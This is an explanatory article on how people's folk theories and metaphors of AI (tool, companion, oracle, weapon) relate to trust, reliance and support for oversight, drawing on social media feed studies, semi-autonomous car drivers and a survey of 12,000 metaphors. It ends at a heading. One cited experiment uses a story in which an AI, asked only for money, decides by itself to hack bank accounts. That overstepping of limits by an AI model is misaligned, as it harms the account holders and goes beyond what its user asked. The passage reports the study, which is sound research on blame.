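# How people's ideas of what AI is for affect trust and public oversight

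## What lay ideas of AI are and how they are studied

Most people encounter artificial intelligence (AI) in products that others built, such as chatbots, voice assistants and software that sorts job applications. They form ideas of what AI is, how it behaves and what it is for without knowing how it works inside. Some treat a chatbot as a faster calculator, some treat it as a friend, and some ask it questions they would once have taken to an expert. Others think first of drones and cyberattacks. Researchers in psychology, communication, law and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) collect these lay ideas and study their effects, including whether people who disagree about what AI is for also disagree about how far to trust it and who should check it.

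People's ideas of AI may change how they feel about a system, how often they act on its output, or which policies they support. Evidence of one of these changes is not evidence of the others. For example, a person can dislike a chatbot but use it daily, or enjoy it and still want the government to regulate it.

### Folk theories, mental models, metaphors and framings

A folk theory is an informal, often partial explanation that a person uses to understand and predict how a system behaves. The term came into research on algorithms through studies of social media users. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) identifies four competing definitions in that research. All four treat folk theories as informal knowledge, but they differ on whether that knowledge must be intuitive or explain causes.

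A mental model is a person's inner picture of a thing, which they use to predict what it will do. The picture need not match how the thing actually works. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can use without understanding the thermodynamics of refrigeration. But a mental model must let a person answer "what if" questions, such as what will happen if they turn a dial. According to the paper, people fall back on folk theories when a system is too complex for such a structured model. Folk theories are also broader and can include beliefs about the motives of the company behind the system.

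A metaphor describes one thing as a different kind of thing that it resembles in some way. A framing is a way of presenting or seeing AI as one kind of thing, which makes some features stand out and hides others. The standard definition comes from the study of news. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy.

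A woman who asks a chatbot about a headache that has lasted a week may have a folk theory that it has read the medical websites and repeats what most of them say, so it does well on common complaints and badly on rare ones. As she types, she uses her mental model to predict what the chatbot will do. She expects a different answer if she mentions her blood pressure tablets, and she expects it to have forgotten them by tomorrow. When she tells her husband that it is like having a doctor in the family, she is using a metaphor. The company that sells the app can frame the same software as a symptom checker, which draws attention to whether the list of possible causes is correct, or as a health companion, which draws attention to patience and sympathy. Neither frame draws attention to what the company does with her medical details.

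Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, write that researchers often use "mental model" and "folk theory" interchangeably, which makes results hard to compare. They also give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list, and who may therefore send confidential data to an outside company without noticing.

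### Four framings and what to expect of them

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, lists 55 analogies for AI and the policy questions each one raises. Four broad framings cover many of the comparisons people make. In the tool framing, AI is an instrument for ends that its user sets. In the companion framing, it is a social partner that understands or cares. In the oracle framing, it is an authority to ask for judgments and decisions, and in the weapon framing, it is a means of harm or military power, in one's own hands or a rival's. *From tools to thieves* (2025) used some 12,000 metaphors to study how often Americans use each framing.

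If framings work as Entman described, each of the four should have its own culprit and remedy. The table lists what one would expect for each.

| Framing | What stands out | Who is likely to get the blame | Safeguard it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Reliability, usefulness, cost | The user who misuses it, or the maker of a faulty product | Product testing, liability law, training for users |
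| Companion | Warmth, loyalty, attachment | The company that designs the bond or breaks it | Reminders that it is a machine, privacy rules, protection for children |
| Oracle | Knowledge, apparent impartiality | The system itself, or the institution that let it decide | Accuracy checks, explanations, a right of appeal to a human |
| Weapon | Power, danger, who possesses it | Whoever wields it, especially a rival | Bans and treaties, or a faster build-up at home |

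The entries on safeguards follow LawAI's list fairly closely. That list links the tool analogy to reliability and engineering, the companion to privacy, deception and over-trust, the judge to bias and due process, and the weapon to the laws of war and proliferation. The weapon analogy is unusual because it can support opposite policies. Someone who fears AI as a weapon may want less of it everywhere, or may want their own country to have the most.

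People who see AI as a tool will presumably judge it by its record, those who see it as a companion will go by whether they feel understood, and those who see it as an oracle will defer to it most. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) proposes a version of this idea, that the choice between words such as "tool" and "oracle" shapes whether people over-trust AI or use it too little. This is plausible, but it covers both feelings and behaviour, which need separate tests.

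There is some experimental evidence for the column on blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 British and American participants read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out, participants rated the user's blame at 87 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user only asked for money and the AI chose hacking by itself, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. So participants put most of the blame on the user when the AI only carried out orders, as a tool would. When the story also included the developer, participants judged the developer highly causal too, and assigned less responsibility to the user but not to the AI. These stories varied what the AI did, so the study doesn't show whether a different label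 for the AI would shift blame as much if the events stayed the same.

People may blame an AI for harm, but no court can make it pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a fake kidnapping call with a cloned voice. Of these mock jurors, 36% assigned part of the fault to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new division. Jurors who had blamed the AI often shifted that blame to the victim or the user, in 27% to 73% of cases depending on the method of counting. Seeing AI as a culprit in its own right can therefore cost the victim money.

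One person can hold more than one of the four framings. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term chatbot users, describes people who switch between treating the system as an instrument and treating it as human-like, depending on the risk they face at the moment. *Generative Confidants* (2026) found that people who turn to AI for emotional support felt they were chatting with a friend while knowing they were using an information processing system. Some of them also called it objective and unbiased, which fits an oracle better than a friend. A survey that records only one framing per person will miss these shifts and combinations.

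### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust here means a person's stated or felt confidence in a system. Reliance means what the person does with the system's output, such as adopting its answer. The two do not always match. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people may accept advice from an AI despite reservations about it. An employee whose firm has bought an AI system may also have to use it, whether or not they trust it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the AI when they should.

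Trust in an AI system is calibrated if it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Over-reliance means following the system's output when it is wrong, and researchers can measure it as the share of wrong answers that a person follows. Under-reliance means rejecting right answers.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Three people use it, and the more each person trusts it, the more often they follow its answers. Because each question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the question right.

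| User | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Answers followed in all | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Follows 90% of right answers, 50% of wrong ones | 72 | 10 | 82 | 72 + 10 = 82 |
| Follows 60% of both | 48 | 12 | 60 | 48 + 8 = 56 |

Being more sceptical does not necessarily make a user better at judging which answers to follow. The user who follows 60% of everything is the most sceptical of the three and does by far the worst, because most answers are right and this user rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. This user even over-relies more than the one who scores 82, following 60% of the wrong answers rather than 50%, despite following far fewer answers overall.

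To score more than the 80 earned by always agreeing, a user must reject wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they reject right ones, because right answers are four times as common. If *a* is the share of right answers the user follows and *b* the share of wrong ones, the score is 80*a* + 20(1 − *b*), which exceeds 80 only if 1 − *b* is more than four times 1 − *a*. The user who scores 82 is just above this threshold, rejecting 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. With an AI that is right 95 times in 100, the required ratio rises to 19, so it becomes harder for users to benefit from doubting answers as systems improve.

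The woman with the headache is in this position. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team assessed 888 answers that four chatbots, since superseded, gave to 222 questions from patients. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. A warning that made her doubt every answer equally would lead her to miss a good deal of sound advice. Some sign of which answers to doubt would help her.

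Over-reliance rates differ between studies partly because researchers count different things. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their mind. Without that first answer, researchers cannot tell whether a person followed the AI or already agreed with it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, counts how often the AI misled people who were initially correct. By that measure, over-reliance was 1.7%, but it rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer. Neither figure is comparable with the 50% in the example above, which is a percentage of all wrong answers.

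### Demand for safeguards and political feasibility

Demand for safeguards is public support for rules, limits or checks on AI, expressed in surveys or through actions such as protest. Political feasibility is how likely it is that a government adopts a form of oversight and that the oversight lasts, given opinion, priorities, organised interests and institutions. If 75% of voters told a pollster that an independent body should test medical chatbots, demand would be high. The proposal could still fail if hardly any of those voters ranked it among their main concerns, if the companies lobbied against it, or if no agency had the legal power to do the testing. A technical rule that few voters have heard of can pass easily when no organised group objects.

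Public demand for AI regulation is hard to measure because answers depend on how the question is worded. Entman cites American polls on AIDS in which a majority supported the rights of patients when the question emphasized civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it emphasized public health. He thinks there may be no way to tell which of two such results is the public's real opinion. Any figure for support of AI regulation should therefore be reported with the wording of the question.

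A single metaphor may change such answers. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city; the statistics were identical. Among those who read about a beast, 74% proposed policing and punishment, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Only 3% named the metaphor as an influence on their answer. Still, most students proposed enforcement under both metaphors. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported later experiments in which the metaphors swayed Republicans less than Democrats and independents.

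The finding is also contested. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, objected that the original design had no group that read a text without a metaphor and no measure of what people thought beforehand. Comparing "beast" with "virus" therefore cannot show whether either word changed anyone's opinion. The same objection applies to any study that compares two framings of AI without including a neutral description.

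There is less evidence that framings affect feasibility, and most of it is historical. LawAI recounts the argument that vivid descriptions of injuries helped the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, and that a similar approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots". But campaigns fail for many reasons besides their wording. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that legislative committee reports in American states often relied on inconsistent metaphors instead of a precise definition of AI.

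### Interviews, surveys and experiments

Researchers usually find out which lay ideas exist by interviewing people. They can ask people to think aloud as they use a chatbot, explain it to someone else or draw it, and may hear a theory that no questionnaire would have included. *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) reviewed 169 works on how people understand algorithms and found that 57% used qualitative methods such as these. Only ten were survey experiments. Researchers therefore know more about the variety of lay ideas than about their effects. Twenty interviews cannot establish how common an idea is, and people may make up a theory during an interview that they never use otherwise.

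Representative surveys show how common an idea is and what tends to go with it, but they provide weak evidence about causes. If people who call AI a companion also trust it more, using the word may have raised their trust, trusting AI may have led them to use the word, or loneliness may have led to both.

To separate these possibilities, researchers use randomised experiments, in which chance decides who sees which version of something. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a symptom-assessment chatbot. With groups of that size, differences in age, health or attitude largely even out, so a clear difference in results must come from the versions. Framing experiments work the same way, except that researchers keep the chatbot the same and vary its description. Their weakness is that participants typically read a paragraph and answer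 questions minutes later, whereas lay ideas of AI build up over months of use, news and conversation.

Researchers who run an experiment can also fool themselves by trying many comparisons and reporting the one that worked. To guard against this, they can preregister the study by filing a public, dated record of their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Popowski and colleagues preregistered an experiment in which 1,250 people had to predict how social media algorithms would rank posts. They expected good predictions only where an algorithm followed one familiar concept and applied it as a person would. The results matched this expectation, even for algorithms built on large language models, and accuracy fell close to chance when any of these conditions failed. Preregistration lets readers see whether a result was the one the researchers set out to test, though it does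 not make a study large or realistic.

An effect size measures how big a difference is, which a test of statistical significance does not. The common measure, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual answers spread). If people who read that a chatbot is a companion rate their trust at 64 out of 100 on average, people who read that it is a tool rate theirs at 60, and the standard deviation is 20, then *d* is 4/20, or 0.2. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Small effects take many participants to detect. Carro and Lagnado calculated that they needed 64 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, and the same calculation gives about 400 per group for an effect of 0.2. If an experiment with 50 people per group finds no effect of a framing, the framing may still have one.

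## What Facebook and Twitter users believed about their feeds

Much of the research on folk theories of algorithms began with social media feeds. Facebook's News Feed, the list of updates on a user's home page, dates from 2006, and by September 2014 an average of 864 million people used it each day. Facebook's software chose which of their friends' posts to show them, and the company gave few details of how it chose. Twitter was still showing the newest posts first when a rumour spread in 2016 that this would end. Feeds like these are simpler than today's chatbots, but their users were in much the same position because they used a system every day without a manual for it.

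### A filter most participants had not noticed

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. To find out who knew that Facebook filtered their feeds, without revealing that it did, they asked participants to imagine that a friend had posted a story for all her friends to see, and to say whether it would appear in their own feeds. Judging by their answers, 25 of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left anything out. These participants thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

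The researchers then showed everyone what the filter had removed. Their program, FeedVis, displayed every post by the participant's friends over up to a week next to only the posts that Facebook had included. Eleven of the 25 found they had been wrong about particular people. Seven had assumed that certain friends simply did not post, and one thought a friend with family troubles had closed her account. A woman who had never seen anything from one friend said, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person."

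Nineteen participants, including some who had known about the filter, were dissatisfied or angry about the missing posts. Nine thought it was not Facebook's place to choose for them. But the anger often faded before the end of the visit, which lasted one to three hours. Many of the hidden posts turned out to be birthday greetings or exchanges between other people, and 21 of the 40 participants came to appreciate the filter. When the researchers let them rearrange the results, participants moved 43% of the friends but only 17% of the posts, so they seem to have cared more about which friends were missing than which posts.

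Two to six months later, the researchers emailed all 40 participants, and 30 replied. Eslami and colleagues report that 83% of these had changed how they used Facebook, but they also mention nine people who had not, which would make the figure 70%. Twenty-one people had begun to steer their feeds, for example by sorting posts by date or being choosier about what they "liked". Satisfaction with the feed was the same or higher for 24 people and lower for six. The woman who had misjudged her friendship stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to. These results are self-reported, and the study had no comparison group that did not use FeedVis, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

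The extent of the ignorance is also uncertain. Even a random sample of 40 people would leave the true share between about 47% and 76%, and this sample was not random. *The algorithmic imaginary* (Bucher, 2016) contrasts the result with a 2015 survey by Rader and Gray, in which 75% of 464 respondents did not think they saw everything their friends posted. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because someone who thinks they miss posts by scrolling too fast would say in a survey that they don't see everything, yet would count as unaware in the Illinois interviews.

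How long participants had been on Facebook made no noticeable difference to whether they knew about the filter. Those who knew visited Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with seven times for the others, and all seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew. Page managers can see how many people each post reaches, which is a sign of filtering. Most users didn't have this evidence, and they didn't get it from scrolling through their filtered feeds every day.

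### Ten theories of the News Feed

In *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami and several of the same colleagues studied how people thought the filter worked. The 40 participants were probably the same people as in the 2015 paper, because that paper had left the theories participants voiced in its sessions for a later article. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence.

Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* lists the ten folk theories the researchers counted, with quotations from users. The "personal engagement" theory held that the more users interacted with a friend, the more of that friend's posts they saw. One user usually hid things after liking them to avoid hearing about them all the time. The "global popularity" theory held that likes and comments spread a post to more people. Under the "control panel"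 theory, the feed reflected users' own settings and what they had previously hidden. Believers in the "Eye of Providence" theory saw Facebook as all-seeing and impossible to understand. One man who kept seeing friends' very liberal posts concluded that Facebook had worked out his own politics. The other six theories explained the feed by the format of a post, its originality, similarity between friends, how much a friend posted, how new the friendship was, or chance.

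FeedVis was what designers call a "seamful" interface, one that gives visible hints of an automated process instead of hiding it. With these hints, participants quickly developed theories about their feeds and made plans based on them. But when the researchers asked participants how they would change what appeared in their feeds, they drew on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and the control panel, which both connect the feed to something the user can do. Eight people couldn't think of any way to change their feeds. One of them, asked how to make Facebook show her a cousin's story, said, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

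Forty interviews can't show how common each theory was, and larger studies asked different questions. *What's the Folk Theory?* (French and Hancock, 2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds, starting with 3,375 people. In a later survey, Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works*, around half of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't. By then, many people evidently knew that something was choosing which posts they saw, but not how.

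### The protest over Twitter's timeline

In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to use an algorithm to order tweets by their relevance to each user instead of chronologically. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. For *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz collected 102,827 English-language tweets from about 71,000 accounts over the following five days. They sorted 10,050 by hand and trained software to classify the rest.

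Of the hand-sorted tweets, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% positive. Negativity is unsurprising under a hashtag people used to declare Twitter dead, but the researchers also searched two hashtags used to praise Twitter and found little there. The most common reaction was anger without specifics (31%). Another 13% named something they expected to lose, such as following a sports match or an earthquake live, and 12% accused Twitter of copying another platform, typically Facebook.

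Only 23% of the hand-sorted tweets expressed a theory of what the algorithm would do. About seven in ten of these theories described the algorithm abstractly, as an outside force that would somehow spoil the timeline, as the opposite of a timeline, or as whatever Facebook had. The rest named a rule the algorithm would follow, such as favouring popular accounts or whatever Twitter wanted people to see.

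More specific theories tended to come with more specific complaints. Among hand-sorted tweets that voiced a theory, 69% of those that accused Twitter of a cash grab predicted that the algorithm would serve Twitter's own priorities. Of those that only vented, 47% expressed just a general sense that the algorithm would change things. Part of this link comes from the method, because both labels describe the same very short text. The strongest association in the data is between accusing Twitter of copying another platform and predicting that its algorithm would work like another platform's, which is close to counting one statement twice.

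The data also cannot show whether users' folk theories came before their dislike of the change. DeVito and colleagues lean towards the view that folk theories shape how people react to a change, but they accept that users may have disliked the change first and then found a theory to fit. The change that users feared did not happen; according to the researchers, Twitter only added some small features to promote relevant tweets.

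### What the algorithm made people feel

Between October 2014 and June 2015, Bucher looked for the personal stories behind such tweets by searching Twitter for remarks about Facebook's algorithm, writing to 47 of the people who had made them, and holding email interviews with the 25 who agreed. Bucher calls what they described the "algorithmic imaginary", meaning how people think about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they work, and what those ideas lead people to do.

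The stories are mostly about discomfort. A woman who had been sleeping on a slowly deflating air mattress opened Facebook and saw an advertisement for air mattresses. A student who had written about being single and broke, and had shopped for a baby shower gift, got suggestions for dating and pregnancy apps side by side. Another woman, a Democrat in New York, was annoyed that her feed still matched her old schoolmates in rural Texas. Several people mentioned the web designer Eric Meyer. Facebook had shown him a cheerful review of his year with a picture of his daughter, who had died that year. One of the 25 people left Facebook over that case.

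People generally noticed the algorithm when it did something they thought was wrong. Many then changed their behaviour. A musician timed his posts and filled them with enthusiastic words, while a user in the Philippines thought the best response was to confuse whoever was watching. Bucher points out that such tactics also affect the system, because Facebook's software learns from what users click and post. Users who acted on a false belief about their feed could therefore change what it showed.

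Bucher found these people through tweets they had already posted about the algorithm, often in irritation. The interviews therefore describe well what it is like to be upset by a feed, but they are little evidence that people usually notice the algorithm because something upset them.

### When people blame the system

These studies suggest that people who do not know a system is affecting them attribute its effects to other causes, as the Illinois participants did when they blamed their own scrolling or a friend's coldness. They have no reason to ask for control over a system they have never noticed. If they then discover it through a sudden change or a shocking mistake, they seem to blame it and want a say in it.

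When Facebook launched the News Feed in 2006, it suddenly showed all of a user's contacts what had previously appeared only on certain pages. The outcry led the company to apologise and rework the feed. Years later, the public learned that Facebook had altered what users saw to test whether emotions spread online. Stanford's *Folk Theories of Cyber-Social Systems and their Implications for Privacy*, a research project description, links the widespread surprise at this to a belief that the feed was an unfiltered view of friends' lives. Some ChatGPT users later protested in a similar way when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model they had become attached to.

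Users can protest a change that is only rumoured, as they did with #RIPTwitter. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) followed 25 LGBTQ+ users, who had strong reasons to care about who saw their posts, for seven weeks. DeVito counted as a change any difference users perceived, whether or not the platform had altered anything, reasoning that people adapt and even protest according to what they believe.

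People can also notice a system without blaming it. Of the 15 Illinois participants who already knew about the filter, 12 had worked it out by comparing how often different friends appeared, and seven thought it was obviously necessary given how much people post. In FeedVis, they were upset by the absence of particular friends and relatives whose posts they expected to see. Broken expectations seem to matter more than discovering an algorithm.

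Explaining the system can calm people, as FeedVis did, but it may not persuade them. *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (Eslamimehdiabadi, 2019), a dissertation by the researcher who led the Facebook studies, tested different amounts of explanation for an algorithm that filters online reviews. More explanation helped people understand a decision but did not change whether they agreed with it.

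Users in these cases blamed the companies and directed their demands at them. None of the studies examined whether users wanted a law or an outside regulator, and the #RIPTwitter protesters mostly wanted Twitter to leave the product alone. The research is evidence about users' feelings and behaviour and about customer pressure on companies, but it cannot show that people who discover a hidden algorithm become more likely to support public oversight.

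### Whether the theories were true

The early researchers rarely checked whether users' theories were correct, and could hardly have done so, because the companies kept the rules secret and often changed them. One of the Illinois participants believed that adding a photo to a post reduced its audience, while a woman in Bucher's study posted several photos at a time to increase hers. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues told the 28 people they interviewed for *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018) that there were no wrong answers. They argued that a folk theory is good enough if it helps a person reach their goals.

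A well-known 1986 study of home heating by Willett Kempton supports this view. Kempton found that some people treat a thermostat like a tap, as if a higher setting made the heat flow faster. This theory is wrong, since a thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Yet people who believe it sometimes use less energy than those who understand the device better.

In a 2026 experiment, Popowski and colleagues tested how accurately participants could predict the behavior of 25 algorithms that ranked political posts. Participants could reliably predict only the algorithms that followed a single familiar idea as a person would. They could not reliably predict even some that did little more than count words.

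Commercial feeds usually combine many signals, such as likes, shares, comments, viewing time and the age of a post. In 2015, Eslami and colleagues put the number of factors in Facebook's feed at close to 100,000. If the 2026 result applies to Facebook, its users could not have predicted their feeds well, however carefully they watched them. It would also help explain why they settled on simple theories such as personal engagement, since participants in the experiment also favoured simple, familiar ideas. The #RIPTwitter protesters wanted to keep a feed that anyone could predict because it ordered posts by time. Popowski and colleagues argue that a company could also make a complex feed predictable by building it around one idea that its users share.

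A wrong theory about a feed may lose someone an audience or a friendship, but a wrong theory about a car can be dangerous. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American drivers of semi-autonomous cars, which can steer and control their speed but need a driver ready to take over. Twelve drove Teslas. Many of their theories were about what the car could "see". One driver thought too many moving objects overwhelmed it, and another thought it stopped working on empty roads because it had too little input. One man's car had swerved around a deer but would drive straight through large boxes and potholes. Another said his car avoided only things that looked like traffic cones.

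Drivers used these theories to decide when to rely on the car. One switched the system off near crowded boardwalks, which is calibrated trust if he was right about its weakness. A driver who wrongly expects the car to stop for a box in the road will rely on it too much at full speed. Drivers could only guess at the causes of some failures. For "phantom braking", when the car slows sharply for no visible reason, one driver suggested an optical illusion and another suggested the shadows of overpasses. The interviews cannot show which theories were right, or whether a wrong one ever caused a crash. All 16 drivers had owned their cars for at least six months, so the sample leaves out anyone who gave up sooner.

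The cars only partly fit the mechanism. Their drivers noticed the software all the time, often because it suddenly failed, and they complained about it. But they mostly coped alone, by changing settings, avoiding certain roads or keeping their hands close to the wheel. Only one described using a built-in button that sends a recording to the manufacturer's engineers, and he did not know what happened to the recordings. Drivers who wanted more say over the car did not always want it to be more careful. One thought it would run more smoothly if the manufacturer relaxed some precautions, for instance by letting it roll through stop signs when no other cars were around.

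## What Americans say AI is like: a study of 12,000 metaphors

Interviews with 40 Facebook users could uncover ten theories of the News Feed but could not show how common each one was. *From tools to thieves* is the largest attempt to count people's ideas about AI in general. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp collected metaphors from Americans between May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, and August 2024.

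### Collecting and sorting the answers

The researchers recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 separate months through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Participants then completed a sentence saying what AI is like and why. To keep out answers written by AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, leaving 11,790.

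The researchers used software for the first round of sorting. They deleted words that appeared in many answers, such as "AI", so that answers would not look alike just because they shared those words. They then used a language model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and ran a program that groups answers with similar lists. The program does not need the number of groups set in advance and can leave answers out. It put about 80% of the answers into 50 groups.

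The researchers then discussed the groups and merged those that shared an idea, which left 20. For example, they combined answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef mixing ingredients and called the result "synthesizer". Finally, they compared each leftover answer with the average of every group to see whether it belonged there. The 20 groups contain 10,629 answers, so about a tenth still did not fit any of them.

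The most common metaphors for AI were a tool such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). About 4% of the answers compared AI to a child and 3% to a teacher. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called it a thief.

The sample was much younger and better educated than American adults overall, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as nationally representative. In a typical month, fewer than 3% of participants were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. About two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with fewer than 40% of adults. The percentages therefore describe Americans who take online surveys better than Americans in general.

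### Scoring the metaphors

The researchers also measured how human-like, warm and competent AI seemed in each answer. To score anthropomorphism, they used a method that hides the word for AI in a sentence and has a language model calculate how likely different pronouns are to fill the gap. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a human pronoun, such as "she", to that of a non-human one, such as "it". If the human pronoun is more likely, the score is above zero and the answer counts as anthropomorphic.

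To score warmth and competence, the researchers started with 6,180 words that earlier studies had linked to high or low levels of these qualities. They averaged the embeddings of the warm words and subtracted the average for the cold words, which gives a direction from cold to warm. The warmth score, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely an answer's embedding points in that direction. They scored competence the same way.

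These scores can be badly wrong for single answers. "It grinds my gears" scored as warm, while a comparison to a friend who can't get up and leave scored as cold. Random errors like these mostly cancel out in averages over hundreds of answers. On average, "friend" scored high on warmth and middling on competence, while "search engine" scored higher on competence and lower on warmth. All 20 groups averaged above zero on both, except "thief", which was below zero on warmth. But nobody knows whether zero on this scale means neutral, so the differences between groups are more informative than nearly all the scores being positive.

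Another weakness of the anthropomorphism score is that someone who writes that AI "thinks about your question" may believe it has a mind, or may just not know another verb. *Where Information Comes From*, a report by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, found that people interviewed in the United States and India had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and fell back on words such as "thinking".

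### How the metaphors changed

Over the study period, anthropomorphism rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, friend, assistant, god, child or robot, and less likely to compare it to a computer, search engine, synthesizer or mirror. The size of the rise in warmth is hard to interpret because a percentage change means little on a scale without a natural zero. The direction is clearer because the metaphors changed in the same way as the scores.

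Cheng and colleagues surveyed different people each month, so they could not observe anyone changing their mind. The share of White participants also fell from 74% in May 2023 to 61% in April 2024, and participants of other races gave more anthropomorphic answers. This could explain only a small part of the rise in anthropomorphic answers. Even if participants of other races gave them 10 percentage points more often, the 13-point shift would raise the overall share by just 1.3 points.

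### What metaphors reveal about trust

After giving their metaphor, participants rated how much they trusted AI to be accurate, safe and good for most people. They also rated how willing they were to adopt it, for example by relying on its information, depending on its decisions or telling it their feelings. According to the study's summary, metaphors and perceptions predict trust with an *r*² of 0.21 and willingness to adopt AI with an *r*² of 0.18.

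An *r*² of 0.21 means that a statistical model predicts participants' trust scores with 21% less squared error than guessing the average for everyone, which is the best guess without further information. The model leaves the other 79% of the variation unexplained.

Metaphors explain only part of the 21%. In the first of the model's three steps, age, gender, race, the month of the survey and how much people used AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups brought this to 15%, and adding the scores for anthropomorphism, warmth and competence brought it to 21%. For adoption, the figures were 10%, 13% and 18%. People's one-sentence descriptions of what AI is like therefore added about nine percentage points for trust and eight for adoption, a modest but real contribution.

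Cheng and colleagues single out "god", "brain" and "thief" as the strongest predictors of trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. With everything else in the model held equal, people who called AI a thief rated their trust 0.60 points lower on a five-point scale and their willingness to adopt it 0.69 points lower on a seven-point scale, though these results come from only 57 people. Trust was 0.16 points higher among people who chose "god" and 0.15 higher among those who chose "brain", and willingness to adopt was 0.40 and 0.23 points higher. Cheng and colleagues don't single out "synthesizer", but it also predicted lower trust (−0.22) and lower willingness to adopt (−0.39). Calling AI a tool made almost no difference to either rating.

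People who described AI as a "friend", "teacher" or "assistant" trusted it more, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for warmth and competence scores. This suggests that these metaphors were linked to trust because they conveyed warmth or competence. Anthropomorphism had a much weaker link with trust. Trust differed by 0.24 points between the least and most human-like answers, compared with 1.26 points for warmth and 1.23 for competence.

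Like other surveys, this one can't show that a metaphor causes trust. Someone whose drawings a company used without permission, for example, may both distrust AI and call it a thief. Some metaphors also already express the attitude they are supposed to predict. One participant wrote, "AI is like a trusted professor because it always has the right answer," so a high trust rating from that person adds little information. Everyone also gave a metaphor before the ratings, and thinking of one may have influenced how they answered.

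The survey provides evidence about trust in AI. Its adoption questions also provide limited evidence about reliance, and are relevant to what people ask AI to decide for them. The survey did not test whether participants followed wrong answers from an AI or ask which rules they wanted for it.

### Differences between groups of people

Women and non-binary participants trusted AI less than men did, and their metaphors portrayed it as less warm and less competent but more human-like. They chose "robot" and "genie" more often, while men more often chose "teacher", "search engine" and "computer". Seeing AI as more human-like therefore does not always mean trusting it more.

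Participants of colour trusted AI more than white participants did, and their metaphors described it as warmer, more competent and more human-like. "Genie" and "god" were more common among them, and "search engine" was more common among white participants. Cheng and colleagues found this surprising, given the evidence that AI systems often work worse for people who are not white.

Older people trusted AI more, which also surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found the opposite. But "older" here means 38 and over, and the sample contained hardly any pensioners. People in their fifties who do paid online studies are probably more at ease with technology than others their age. The older group compared AI to a friend more often, and used metaphors that made AI seem more human-like but less competent.

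### The four framings in the answers

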